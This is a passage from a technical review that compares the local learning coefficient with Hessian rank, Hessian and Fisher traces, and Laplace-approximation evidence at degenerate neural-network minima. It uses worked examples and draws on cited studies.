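Each hidden unit has d incoming and p outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by a number α and dividing the outgoing ones by α² leaves the unit's contribution unchanged. Lengthening the incoming vector therefore has the same effect as scaling up the outgoing one, so each unit contributes p + d − 1 directions instead of p + d. The second term in the minimum is the number of coefficients in p quadratic functions of d inputs, which limits the total number of directions however many hidden units there are. With four inputs and three outputs, a network with two hidden units has 14 weights and λ = 6, and one with ten hidden units has 70 weights and λ = 15.

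Similar counts appeared earlier in work on how many parameters a network effectively uses. In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) derived the Hessian rank of linear networks of any depth. At a perfect fit, the rank is q(s + p − q), where s is now the number of independent input dimensions and q is the smallest of s, p and the hidden widths. This is the number of free parameters in a p-by-s matrix of rank q. A linear network with 784 independent inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs has 89,400 weights but a Hessian rank of 7,840, so λ = 3,920. At initialisation, the network's errors add a second term to the Hessian, and the rank is 11,640.

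The formula assumes that every weight matrix has full rank. The network with a spare hidden unit violates this assumption. The formula gives 22 for it, but the three solutions had ranks 14, 21 and 12. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singh and colleagues prove an upper bound of s + p − 1 per active unit, where the subtracted 1 is again the direction lost to rescaling.

### Where the count fails

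The multi-output formula assumes that the hidden units are in general position, which is never true with a single output. With two units, turning w_1 towards w_2 changes Q in the same way as turning w_2 towards w_1, so the formula counts this direction twice. For four inputs and no biases, the formula gives λ = 4, but the correct value is 7/2.

Spare units cause larger problems, for example when the same ten-weight network has a target that needs only one hidden unit. If the inputs are Gaussian, the loss is comparable to the sum of the squared errors in Q, and we can work out λ by hand.

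| State of the spare unit | Rank r | r/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight zero, incoming weights not parallel to the working unit's | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Same incoming weights as the working unit, both outgoing weights non-zero | 4 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Incoming weights zero, outgoing weight non-zero | 4 | 2 | 2.75 |
| All weights zero | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

Only the first row satisfies the smooth-surface condition. In the second row, moving the two copies in opposite directions has no second-order effect on the loss, but raises it at fourth order in three coordinates. These coordinates add 3/4 to λ. The minima still form a smooth surface, but it has three dimensions instead of the six that the condition requires. In the last row, surfaces of minima cross.

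Cullen and colleagues suggest replacing K with the number of distinct non-zero units when a solution has fewer than K of them, provided the solution is locally smooth and the remaining units are in general position. Here, this substitution would give λ = 2, which is correct for a network without the spare unit but too low in every row of the table.

The modular addition task violates another assumption, that every change in the quadratic functions affects the outputs on the data. For the solution that generalises, the paper uses λ = ½K(3p − 1), which is 80,896 in the main experiment. But at a perfect fit, the Hessian rank cannot exceed the number of input pairs times the number of outputs. With all 2,809 pairs and 53 outputs, that limit is 148,877, and half of it is about 74,400. With the 40% of pairs used for training in the paper's standard setup, half the limit is about 29,800. The formula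 therefore cannot be right at any regular solution of this network. It also overcounts in narrower networks, because adding a constant to a unit's weights for the first number and subtracting it from those for the second changes nothing, so each unit loses two directions instead of one.

The formulas do not support the paper's account of grokking either. It describes grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising one with a lower λ, but its formulas give 27,136 for the first and 80,896 for the second. These values are not comparable, because the first treats 108,544 incoming weights as fixed. In the experiments, the final sampled LLC estimate grows linearly with K and with p, as the formula predicts. This is weak evidence for the formula, since the number of weights, 3pK, grows in the same way. The absolute values cannot show whether the formula is right, because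 changing the sampler's settings changed the estimates by orders of magnitude.

The remaining assumption is smoothness. Muta and Imaizumi compared Hessian eigenvalues with sampled LLC estimates in small networks that compute the zero function. With GELU, a smooth activation, 2λ̂ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. With ReLU, the results did not clearly support the bound. ReLU networks require separate calculations, such as Aoyagi's for networks with one hidden layer in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025).

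### Formulas beyond the quadratic case

Some minima that violate the condition still have a simple λ. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, considers models in which r parameters affect the log-likelihood at first order and the other d − r first affect it at order k. If the random coefficients of these leading terms are linearly independent in the required sense, then

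λ = r/2 + (d − r)/(2k),

where d is again the number of parameters. For k = 2 this is the upper bound (d + r)/4. The two copied units in the table follow the same pattern once we set aside the flat directions: r is 4, three coordinates enter at order 2, and λ = 2 + 3/4.

A follow-up, *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024), extends the method to points where the set of perfect solutions is smooth. The model's global coefficient is the smallest λ over all perfect solutions, so λ at any one of them is an upper bound. This bound can be far too high if the smallest λ occurs where surfaces of solutions cross, which is why Kurumadani later derived bounds for networks with one hidden layer by treating such points directly.

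A network with one input, ten tanh units and one output has nine spare units when the target needs only one. If the spare units have zero outgoing weights and distinct, non-zero incoming weights, the smooth-surface condition holds. The working unit contributes two directions and each spare unit one, so the rank is 11 and λ = 11/2. If all the weights of the spare units are zero instead, the rank is only 2, and half of it is 1. In the bound, the odd powers 1 + 3 + 5 sum to nine, the number of spare incoming weights, so three terms add 3/2 and λ is 5/2, which equals the known global coefficient. Half the rank is therefore exact at the first solution but less than half of λ at the second, although both compute the same function.

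Kurumadani also considers spare units that copy the working unit's incoming weight and have zero outgoing weights. The available powers are then 2, 3, 4 and so on. For this network, the copies give a smaller bound than the zero weights when there are up to eight spare units. The two bounds are equal at nine, and the zero weights give the smaller bound from ten onwards.

### Does training end at regular minima?

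One argument that half the Hessian rank is exact comes from Sard's theorem, a result about smooth maps. If a network has smooth activations and more parameters than training targets (examples times outputs), then for almost every choice of target values, the perfect fits form a smooth surface and the Hessian has the largest possible rank at each of them. In the loss (ab − c)², the only exception is c = 0. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) develops this geometry for any architecture whose outputs are smooth functions of the weights.

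By this argument, half the Hessian rank is exactly λ for the training loss, but the rank is the same at every perfect fit, so this λ cannot distinguish memorising from generalising. Differences appear only for exceptional targets, which may include targets that a smaller network could produce.

For such targets, the answer depends on what the spare units do. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) divides the perfect solutions of networks with one hidden layer into families, according to which units share incoming weights. Given enough examples, the smooth-surface condition holds on a dense open subset of some families and provably fails on others. Spare units may, for instance, cancel in pairs, with equal incoming and opposite outgoing weights. If three spare units share incoming weights and their outgoing weights sum to zero, separating them produces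 a fourth-order rise in the loss, and the condition fails.

Singh and colleagues prove that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) preserves the rank of each weight matrix in linear networks at every finite time. The proof requires square matrices, a balanced initialisation and centred data. In their experiments, the rank also persisted in a small ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. Matrices that start with full rank therefore tend to keep it, although they may approach lower rank without ever reaching it.

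*Variable projection framework for the reduced-rank matrix approximation problem by weighted least-squares* (2025) cites a proof that the smooth-surface condition is essentially equivalent to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss. Close to a regular minimum, gradient flow therefore reduces the excess loss exponentially, whereas on y⁴ the loss falls only as 1/t² with training time t. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves the condition at regular minima of a simple attention model and uses it to show that gradient flow converges to them from nearby. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) derives the same quadratic shape near the perfect fits of squared-error networks, but its general convergence theorem assumes that the training path stays close to them. Neither paper shows that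 ordinary training reaches such minima from a random start.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pushes training towards the crossings. If a spare unit's outgoing weights are zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to its incoming weights is also zero, so weight decay gradually shrinks them to zero. This leads to a crossing, where half the Hessian rank is less than λ. Bayesian learning can also favour crossings, because λ at a crossing is never higher than at the regular minima arbitrarily close to it.

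A trained network may also be at a regular minimum so close to a crossing that the two are hard to tell apart. If c = 0.001, the loss (ab − c)² has a regular minimum at a = b = √c, with λ = 1/2. Its one non-zero Hessian eigenvalue is 4c = 0.004, so discarding eigenvalues below 0.01 gives a rank of zero. Singh and colleagues found many tiny non-zero eigenvalues in a tanh network and recommend ignoring them when estimating rank. Discarding them barely changes the Hessian as a matrix, but at a regular minimum each discarded eigenvalue, however small, lowers the estimate of λ by 1/2.

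## Hessian trace: steepness in place of a scaling exponent

The Hessian trace is the sum of the Hessian eigenvalues. Unlike the numerical rank, it needs no threshold for small eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 0.004 adds only 0.004 to the trace, which hardly matters next to an eigenvalue of 10, whereas the rank counts both equally if they exceed the threshold. The trace measures how steeply the loss rises, whereas λ measures how fast the low-loss volume shrinks, so the two can order even the simplest minima differently.

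### Estimating the trace with random vectors

The trace also equals the sum of the diagonal entries of H. Computing these entries one at a time would take d Hessian-vector products, so researchers usually use Hutchinson's estimator. They draw a random vector v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute vᵀHv, which is the sum of H_ij·v_i·v_j over all i and j. The average of v_i·v_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal entries remain:

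E[vᵀHv] = Σ H_ii = Tr(H).

*PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) explains how to compute Hv without storing H. The software computes the gradient g, takes the dot product gᵀv with v held fixed, and differentiates that number with respect to the parameters. The vectors have to be random because, as Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) point out in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, any fixed set can miss the important directions of some matrix almost entirely.

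The average over k Gaussian vectors has variance 2‖H‖²/k, where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared entries of H. If the entries of v are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the variance is smaller, because v_i² is always 1 and the diagonal entries add no noise. *Accurate Trace Estimation with Fewer Random Bits via Recursive TensorSketch* (2026) gives this variance as 2(‖H‖² − Σ H_ii²)/k. At a minimum of the loss, H has no negative eigenvalues, so ‖H‖ is at most the trace, and 200 Gaussian vectors give a relative standard error of at most 10%. For higher accuracy, *Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco and colleagues, 2020) adds a low-rank approximation of the matrix, so that the number of matrix-vector products needed for a relative error δ grows as 1/δ instead of 1/δ².

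Away from a minimum, positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the trace. The Hessian of x² − y² has trace zero at the origin, although the loss curves in both directions. Cancellation also increases the estimate's relative error, because the absolute error depends on ‖H‖ and not on the trace, as *Dynamic Trace Estimation* (2021) notes for general matrices. Suppose H has 1,990 non-zero eigenvalues, all equal to 1. Its trace is 1,990, and an estimate from 100 Gaussian vectors has a standard error of 6.3. If 990 of the eigenvalues are −1 instead, the trace is 10 but the standard error is still 6.3.

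### The Fisher trace

The trace of the Fisher information matrix is never negative and needs only first derivatives. It is the average of ‖∇log p(y|x)‖², where the input x comes from the data and the output y is a random draw from the model's own predictions. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, derive its relation to the Hessian. If p_k is the probability of output k, then

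−∇²log p_k = −∇²p_k/p_k + (∇log p_k)(∇log p_k)ᵀ.

Averaging over the model's predictions means multiplying by p_k and summing over k. The first term becomes −Σ ∇²p_k, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The second becomes the Fisher matrix, whose trace is the average squared gradient length. When the model matches the true distribution, averaging over its outputs is the same as averaging over the data, so the Fisher trace equals the Hessian trace.

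Using the dataset's labels instead of labels sampled from the model can give a very different number. For example, if a model with one parameter w predicts 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)) = 0.9, the squared gradient is 0.01 when the label is 1 and 0.81 when it is 0. With sampled labels, the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If only half the labels in the dataset are 1, the average over the dataset is 0.41.

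Each gradient must also be squared before averaging, because the average gradient at a minimum is zero. O'Neill and colleagues use 64 samples per model, taking four token positions from each of 16 examples. When they fine-tune with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, they compute the trace over those matrices alone.

### The average loss under noise

The Hessian trace has a direct interpretation. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every parameter, so that w* becomes w* + σz. The gradient at w* is zero, and the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion is ½σ²·zᵀHz. By Hutchinson's identity, its average is ½σ²·Tr(H). The third-order term averages to zero because z and −z are equally likely, so

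E[L(w* + σz)] − L(w*) = ½σ²·Tr(H) + terms of order σ⁴.

PAC-Bayes theory uses this kind of average to bound the generalisation error of a network with randomly perturbed weights. The bound combines the average training loss of the perturbed networks with a penalty for the distance between their weight distribution and one fixed before training. If a solution tolerates large perturbations, the bound can use a wide distribution, which may reduce the penalty. Lau and colleagues point out that the standard PAC-Bayes flatness measure, the average rise in loss under Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction, is therefore approximately ½σ²·Tr(H).

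The sampled LLC estimate λ̂ is also an average loss rise, multiplied by nβ, but its noise adapts to the loss. For a quadratic loss without the spring, the samples have variance 1/(nβh_i) along the i-th eigenvector. That direction raises the average loss by ½h_i/(nβh_i) = 1/(2nβ) and so contributes 1/2 to λ̂, however large h_i is. Under equal noise it raises the average loss by ½σ²h_i. (A spring stiff enough to dominate the loss makes the sampler's noise equal in all directions, so λ̂ becomes proportional to the trace.)

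At a degenerate minimum, directions with zero curvature contribute nothing to the Hessian trace. The losses x²y² and x²y⁴ both have trace zero at the origin, but their λ values are 1/2 and 1/4. Independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate raises the losses on average by σ⁴ and 3σ⁶. Lau and colleagues object to Gaussian noise because the posterior near such a minimum is far from Gaussian.

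### One function, many traces

The loss a·x², with a positive, has Hessian trace 2a. The interval where the loss is at most ε has length 2√(ε/a), which scales as √ε, so λ is 1/2 for every a. Multiplying a by 100 multiplies the trace by 100 and shortens the interval to a tenth of its length at every ε, but leaves λ unchanged.

The trace can also vary between solutions of a single network that compute the same function. For the earlier loss (ab − 1)², every point (α, 1/α) is a perfect solution, with the Hessian

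[ 2/α²  2 ]
[ 2  2α² ].

The Hessian has rank 1 and λ is 1/2 at every solution, but the Hessian's trace is 2(α² + 1/α²), which varies with α. Near each solution, the low-loss set is a strip around the curve of solutions, and the table gives the strip's approximate width.

| α | Trace | Rank | λ | Strip width at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Strip width at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.014 | 0.00014 |
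| 3 | 18.2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.0066 | 0.000066 |
| 10 | 200 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.0020 | 0.000020 |

The strip at α = 10 is about seven times narrower than the one at α = 1. Both become a hundred times narrower when ε falls by a factor of 10,000, so they have the same λ.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned this observation into a general argument against explaining generalisation by flatness. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, they rescale every hidden unit at once, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second layer's by α. The Hessian H becomes DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each first-layer weight and α for each second-layer weight. If the two layers contribute T₁ and T₂ to the original trace, the new trace is

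T₁/α² + α²T₂.

Unless the Hessian is zero, this can be as large as we like. Every such minimum therefore has an equivalent that generalises equally well but is arbitrarily sharp. D is invertible, so the rank does not change.

Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling a deeper network can inflate more than a few eigenvalues. It can push at least r − n_min of them above any chosen value, where r is the rank of the Hessian and n_min is the number of weights in the smallest layer. The linear network with 784 inputs from the previous section has the same rescaling symmetry. Its Hessian has rank 7,840 and its smallest layer has 1,000 weights, so rescaling can make at least 6,840 eigenvalues arbitrarily large.

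Training limits the range of traces we see in practice, but the limit depends on the optimiser. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) studies networks that multiply several single weights together. Their perfect solutions form connected valleys, each with one flattest point. When gradient descent starts near a sharp solution, it moves along the valley until it reaches a flat enough one. Gradient descent with step size η is generally unstable at a minimum with a Hessian eigenvalue above 2/η, so the solution at α = 10 is stable only for step sizes below about 0.01.

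The trace also depends on depth. For the loss (w_1·w_2⋯w_N − 1)², the trace at a perfect solution is 2·Σ 1/w_i², which is at least 2N. With fifty weights, the trace is at least 100, while λ is still 1/2. For linear networks with full weight matrices, *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves that the largest eigenvalue at a minimum can be arbitrarily large if one of the matrices has a small enough norm.

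Normalisation layers make comparisons between architectures even harder. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network to a standard range, so multiplying the weights just before it by 10 has essentially no effect on the output but divides their curvature by 100. Yao and colleagues found that removing batch normalisation from a 20-layer image classifier lowered the Hessian trace, while removing it from 32-layer and 38-layer versions raised it sharply. These differences partly reflect the scale of the weights, so we cannot use them to judge which solution is simpler.

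### Why λ survives a change of coordinates

Rescaling does not change λ because a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse multiplies volumes by bounded factors. These shift log V(ε) by at most a fixed amount, which becomes negligible next to λ·log ε as ε goes to zero. The volume at any particular ε can still change, and the ReLU rescaling multiplies it by α^(n₁−n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers.

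The inverse of the change of variables has to be smooth as well. Substituting x = s³, whose inverse is not smooth at 0, turns the loss x² into s⁶ and lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/6.

The LLC's restriction to a neighbourhood of the solution w* also matters, because the volume of the whole connected low-loss region can be infinite. Dinh and colleagues considered that volume as another definition of flatness and proved that it is infinite for every non-trivial minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The same happens for the loss (ab − 1)², whose low-loss strip follows the hyperbola ab = 1 to infinity and has infinite area even though it keeps getting narrower.

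### Adjusting the trace for scale

Several groups have responded to the rescaling argument by changing the measure. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, multiply each row and column of the Hessian by the size of the corresponding weight, so the trace becomes Σ w_i²H_ii. For (ab − 1)² this is a²·2b² + b²·2a² = 4 at every perfect solution, so it no longer depends on α. But the adjusted trace still isn't λ. For a·x² it is zero, because the weight at the minimum is zero, and for a·(x − 1)² it is 2a. Cullen and colleagues similarly criticize earlier repairs, some of which handle only the rescaling of whole layers.

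*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) divides the eigenvalues by their sum and measures the entropy of the resulting proportions. This removes the overall scale of the Hessian. The paper describes the remaining shape of the spectrum as intrinsic, which is too strong because rescaling the parameters unequally also changes it. For example, the loss x² + y² has two equal eigenvalues, but measuring x in units ten times larger changes the proportions from 50% and 50% to 99% and 1%.

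The trace can be made fully invariant. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures curvature relative to the Fisher matrix G, as in Tr(G⁻¹H), where the factors introduced by a change of coordinates cancel. At a perfect fit under log-loss, however, G equals H. If H is invertible, G⁻¹H is the identity matrix and its trace is the number of parameters. If H is degenerate, we can invert only its non-zero eigenvalues, and the trace is then the rank of H. In both cases, the invariant trace no longer measures steepness.

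The scale-adjusted trace is not always a good predictor of generalisation either. Cheng and colleagues trained many networks per architecture and recorded each one's generalisation gap, its test loss minus its training loss. Among pairs in which one network had both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other, they counted how often that network had the larger gap. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, with the adjusted trace as the measure of sharpness and the norm of the weights as the measure of complexity, this happened in 49.5% of pairs, about the same as guessing. The error rate fell to 3.4% when they replaced the trace with the average loss rise under noise with a standard deviation of half each weight's size. The loss rise under noise this large includes the higher-order terms that the trace ignores.

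The size of this improvement depends on the second measure. When Cheng and colleagues used the norm of the network's outputs instead of its weights, the trace was wrong in 4.1% of pairs, and the larger noise reduced this to 1.5%. For a WideResNet without batch normalisation, both versions were wrong in about 30% of pairs.

The results for fine-tuned language models are also mixed. O'Neill and colleagues compared the Fisher trace with task scores in 220 fine-tuning runs of two 8-billion-parameter models. Validation loss correlated with task scores in the expected direction for all four combinations of model and fine-tuning method. The trace's correlation was weaker and changed sign in one combination. The trace tracked general instruction-following better. Among eight models trained with two optimisers, those with a lower trace per parameter tended to keep more of this ability (a rank correlation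 of −0.71), although eight models are too few to be conclusive.

### When steepness matters more than the exponent

Steepness does affect the low-loss volume. In V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ, with m = 1, the curvature helps to set the constant c. If every eigenvalue is positive, the ellipsoid formula gives

log V(ε) = λ·log ε − ½·Σ log h_i + a constant that depends only on d.

Lau and colleagues call the curvature less significant than the exponent. This is true as the tolerance ε goes to zero, but any real comparison uses a finite tolerance. At ε = 0.01, raising λ by 1 lowers log V by log 100 = 4.6. Multiplying the curvature in one direction by 10,000 lowers it by the same amount, ½·log 10,000. At ε = 10⁻⁶, roughly the tolerance that matters for Bayesian learning from a million examples, raising λ by 1 lowers log V by 13.8, as much as multiplying the curvature in one direction by a trillion.

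A large network has many directions, though, and small changes in each add up. If 10,000 positive eigenvalues all double, log V falls by 5,000·log 2 ≈ 3,466. At ε = 10⁻⁶, this has the same effect as raising λ by about 251. So of two solutions with the same loss, the one with the lower λ could have the smaller volume at every tolerance we could realistically reach.

The trace is only a rough guide to this effect, because the volume depends on the product of the eigenvalues, not their sum. A small trace guarantees a small product, because r positive eigenvalues that sum to T have a product of at most (T/r)^r, but the product need not be large when the trace is. In two dimensions, for example, eigenvalues of 1 and 1 have a trace of 2, and eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01 have a trace of about 100. Both products are 1, so for quadratic losses the two low-loss areas are equal at every ε.

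## Laplace-approximation evidence at a degenerate minimum

The Laplace approximation estimates the Bayesian evidence from the loss and the product of the Hessian eigenvalues at one minimum, so it takes much less computation than sampling. At a degenerate minimum the product is zero and the estimate is infinite. The usual fix makes the estimate finite but can leave out part of the complexity penalty.

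### From the evidence to the determinant

The evidence is Z = ∫ e^(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw, where φ is the prior density, and the free energy is F = −log Z. Laplace's method simplifies the integral in three steps. It replaces the loss by its quadratic expansion around w*, replaces φ(w) by the constant φ(w*), and extends the integral to the whole of space. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of H, what remains is a product of d Gaussian integrals,

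∫ e^(−½·n·h_i·t²) dt = √(2π/(n·h_i)).

Taking the negative logarithm gives

F ≈ nL_n(w*) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(w*).

Only the first two terms grow with n. Keeping these and dropping the rest gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. Many textbooks multiply it by two. In a regular model, this approximation is correct to leading order because λ = d/2.

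If some h_i is zero, the integral in that direction is infinite. Then log det H and F are both minus infinity, which would make the evidence infinite. But the evidence is an average of the likelihood over the prior, so it cannot exceed the largest likelihood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives this failure of the determinant as the reason to use the volume law instead.

### Adding the prior's precision

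The infinity appears because the method treats the prior as constant over an infinitely long line. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision ρ (variance 1/ρ) falls off along that line, so the usual repair keeps its shape in the exponent. We then expand nL_n(w) + (ρ/2)‖w‖² around its own minimum, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) point. The matrix of second derivatives is nH + ρI, and the same Gaussian integral gives

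F ≈ nL_n(w*) + (ρ/2)‖w*‖² + ½ Σ log(1 + n·h_i/ρ),

where w* is now the MAP point and the h_i are the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian there.

In the repaired formula, a direction without curvature adds ½ log 1 = 0 to the penalty. A positive eigenvalue h_i adds about ½ log n + ½ log(h_i/ρ) once n·h_i is much larger than ρ. With r positive eigenvalues, the penalty therefore grows as (r/2) log n. The true penalty grows as λ log n − (m−1) log log n, so to leading order the error grows as (λ − r/2) log n. Since r/2 is at most λ, the repaired formula tends to understate the complexity of degenerate solutions. When the minima form a smooth surface of dimension d − r, λ equals r/2 and the error stays bounded.

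### A model with two weights

The model y = abx + noise shows the size of these errors. The noise has variance 1, the inputs satisfy E[x²] = 1, the weights a and b have standard normal priors, and the true function is zero. The average loss exceeds its minimum by ½a²b². We first use this average loss in place of the training loss to keep sampling noise out of the calculation.

The evidence, relative to the likelihood at the truth, is the prior average of e^(−½na²b²). For a fixed b, averaging over a gives 1/√(1 + nb²). Averaging that over b gives

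Z = (2πn)^(−1/2) · e^(1/(4n)) · K₀(1/(4n)),

where K₀ is a modified Bessel function that grows like log(1/z) as z approaches zero. For large n, Z is therefore close to (log n + 1.50)/√(2πn). The factor log n comes from values of b between about 1/√n and 1, where 1/√(1 + nb²) is close to 1/(√n·|b|). This matches λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the values for x²y² at the origin. Kurumadani's upper bound is exact for this network and gives the same two numbers.

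The table compares the exact penalty −log Z with three approximations, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

| n | Exact penalty | Repaired Laplace at the origin | BIC with two parameters | ½ log n − log log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 1.41 | 0 | 4.61 | 0.78 |
| 10⁴ | 3.15 | 0 | 9.21 | 2.38 |
| 10⁶ | 5.10 | 0 | 13.82 | 4.28 |
| 10⁸ | 7.14 | 0 | 18.42 | 6.30 |

The repaired Laplace formula gives zero because the Hessian at the origin is zero. This amounts to treating the loss as constant over the whole prior, which would make Z equal to 1. The true value of Z at n = 10⁴ is 0.043.

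BIC instead underestimates the evidence, because it subtracts ½ log n from the log evidence for each weight, although the data constrain only the product ab. At n = 10⁴, its estimate of the evidence is about 430 times too small.

The last column grows at the correct rate but omits the bounded terms. These terms total 0.77 nats at n = 10⁴ and approach ½ log 2π = 0.92 as n increases.

In a real dataset, x and y will have some chance correlation. Let s be the average of x·y over the examples, which is typically about 1/√n in size. The training loss then contains the term −s·ab, which makes the origin a saddle point. At n = 10⁴, this effect is stronger than the prior in more than 99% of datasets, and the posterior has two peaks away from the origin.

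If s = 0.01, one peak is at a = b ≈ 0.0995 and the other is its mirror image. Relative to the loss at ab = 0, the Laplace free energy at one peak is 2.50 and the exact value is 2.74. These values are close only by coincidence. At n = 10⁸ with s = 0.0001, the Laplace value is 4.80 and the exact value is 6.68. The Laplace penalty now grows as ¼ log n, which is still too slow.

The formula is much more accurate if the true function is y = x. The excess loss is then ½(ab − 1)², whose minima form a smooth hyperbola. Using the average loss again, the exact free energy at n = 10⁴ is 5.7 nats above the minimum loss. The repaired formula gives 6.3 at the peak near (1, 1), and including the matching peak near (−1, −1) lowers this to 5.6. Both errors stay almost the same as n increases.

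### Is degeneracy an obstacle?

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used the repaired formula to explain why the same kind of model can memorise random labels yet generalise from real ones. They trained logistic regression on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones and compared its evidence with that of a model that guesses at random. Guessing had the higher evidence at every regularisation strength when the labels were random. With real labels, logistic regression had the higher evidence over a range of strengths, and its evidence peaked where the test loss was lowest.

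Smith and Le acknowledged that computing the evidence of a deep network requires care with "degeneracy", but argued that this was not a major limitation because simple cases give enough intuition. By "degeneracy" they meant the equivalent minima that result from permuting hidden units, though Lau and colleagues cite the passage as a claim about degeneracy in general.

Counting all the permuted copies of a layer of 100 distinct units lowers the free energy, the negative log evidence, by log(100!) ≈ 364 nats, whatever the number of examples n. Zero curvature can change the coefficient of log n, so its effect can grow with n.

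The logistic regression experiment cannot show whether zero curvature is harmless. In that model, the loss is exactly constant along any straight line in a direction of zero curvature, so the repaired formula integrates a Gaussian prior along that line without error. In the model y = abx, by contrast, the loss rises at fourth order between the two lines of minima.

In *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) define the entropy of a minimum as minus half the average logarithm of its Hessian eigenvalues, so wide minima have high entropy. They note that this definition assumes non-zero eigenvalues.

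The researchers tested the measure on a network with 1,320 parameters that learned to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in 500 small images. With two outputs per image, the Hessian's rank at a perfect fit is at most 1,000, so at least 320 eigenvalues should be zero. About 10% of the computed eigenvalues were slightly negative. They took the size of the most negative one as the scale of numerical error and discarded every eigenvalue below that size. Across 50 training runs, solutions with higher entropy tended to have lower test error.

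In Zhang and colleagues' example of a linear network with two weights, their entropy varies without limit along the hyperbola of solutions, as the trace does, although they describe it as independent of the parameterisation. The entropy still predicts test error in ordinary training because gradient descent with small steps nearly preserves the difference between the squared norms of the two layers, so networks that start with balanced layers stay balanced. When the researchers started linear networks with very unequal layers, entropy became less correlated with test error, but the total weight norm did not. They conclude that flat minima with singular Hessians need "a more nuanced metric".

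Lau and colleagues propose the LLC as that metric. They accept that the Laplace formula works for "a very benign type of degeneracy" and replace (d/2) log n with λ log n in general. They do not define "benign". Smooth surfaces of minima such as the hyperbola fit the description if we drop the zero eigenvalues or add the prior's precision, but crossings like the one at ab = 0 do not.

### Choosing between networks

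Despite these problems, Laplace evidence has helped researchers choose between real networks. In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation enough to use the repaired formula on image classifiers. They replaced the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian built from the network's first derivatives. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so adding a positive prior precision makes the determinant positive even during training.

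The full matrix is still too large for most networks. One approximation treats each layer separately and builds its matrix from two smaller ones with eigenvalues q_i and w_j. The layer's determinant is the product of q_i·w_j + ρ over all i and j. During training, the method also adjusts ρ for each layer to increase the estimated evidence. On one image classifier, this roughly doubled the training time.

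The estimate does not always favour smaller networks. On a one-dimensional regression problem, it was higher for a network with 5,221 parameters than for one with 151, which fitted the data poorly. Immer and colleagues then compared about 40 networks on each of three image datasets. The rank correlation between evidence and test accuracy was 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.69 on FashionMNIST, where the evidence was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one.

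These correlations show that the estimate can rank networks, but not that its penalty is accurate, since nobody knows the exact evidence for networks of this size. The comparison used a cruder approximation that keeps only the diagonal of a matrix built from squared gradients. Even a poor penalty may leave the networks' order unchanged if they differ enough in how well they fit the data.

How the precision enters the determinant also matters. A common shortcut called damping adds √ρ to both q_i and w_j before multiplying them. If q_i = 0, w_j = 1 and ρ = 0.0001, the correct factor is 0.0001, which adds nothing to the penalty after dividing by ρ. Damping gives 0.0101, which adds 2.3 nats even though the direction has no curvature. When Immer and colleagues trained a fully connected digit classifier with damping, its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.9%, and the estimated log evidence per example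 fell from −0.16 to −2.20.

*Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) later extended the method, using Laplace evidence to learn which changes to the input a network should ignore. The *laplax* paper (2025), which presents a software library for Laplace approximations, describes maximising the Laplace evidence as a common way to choose hyperparameters.

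### Dependence on the prior

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, found that the correlation between Laplace evidence and test accuracy depends heavily on the prior. They followed Immer and colleagues' setup with 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but held the prior precision ρ fixed. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was positive at ρ = 100, negative at ρ = 0.1 and more negative at ρ = 0.001, although the test accuracies barely changed.

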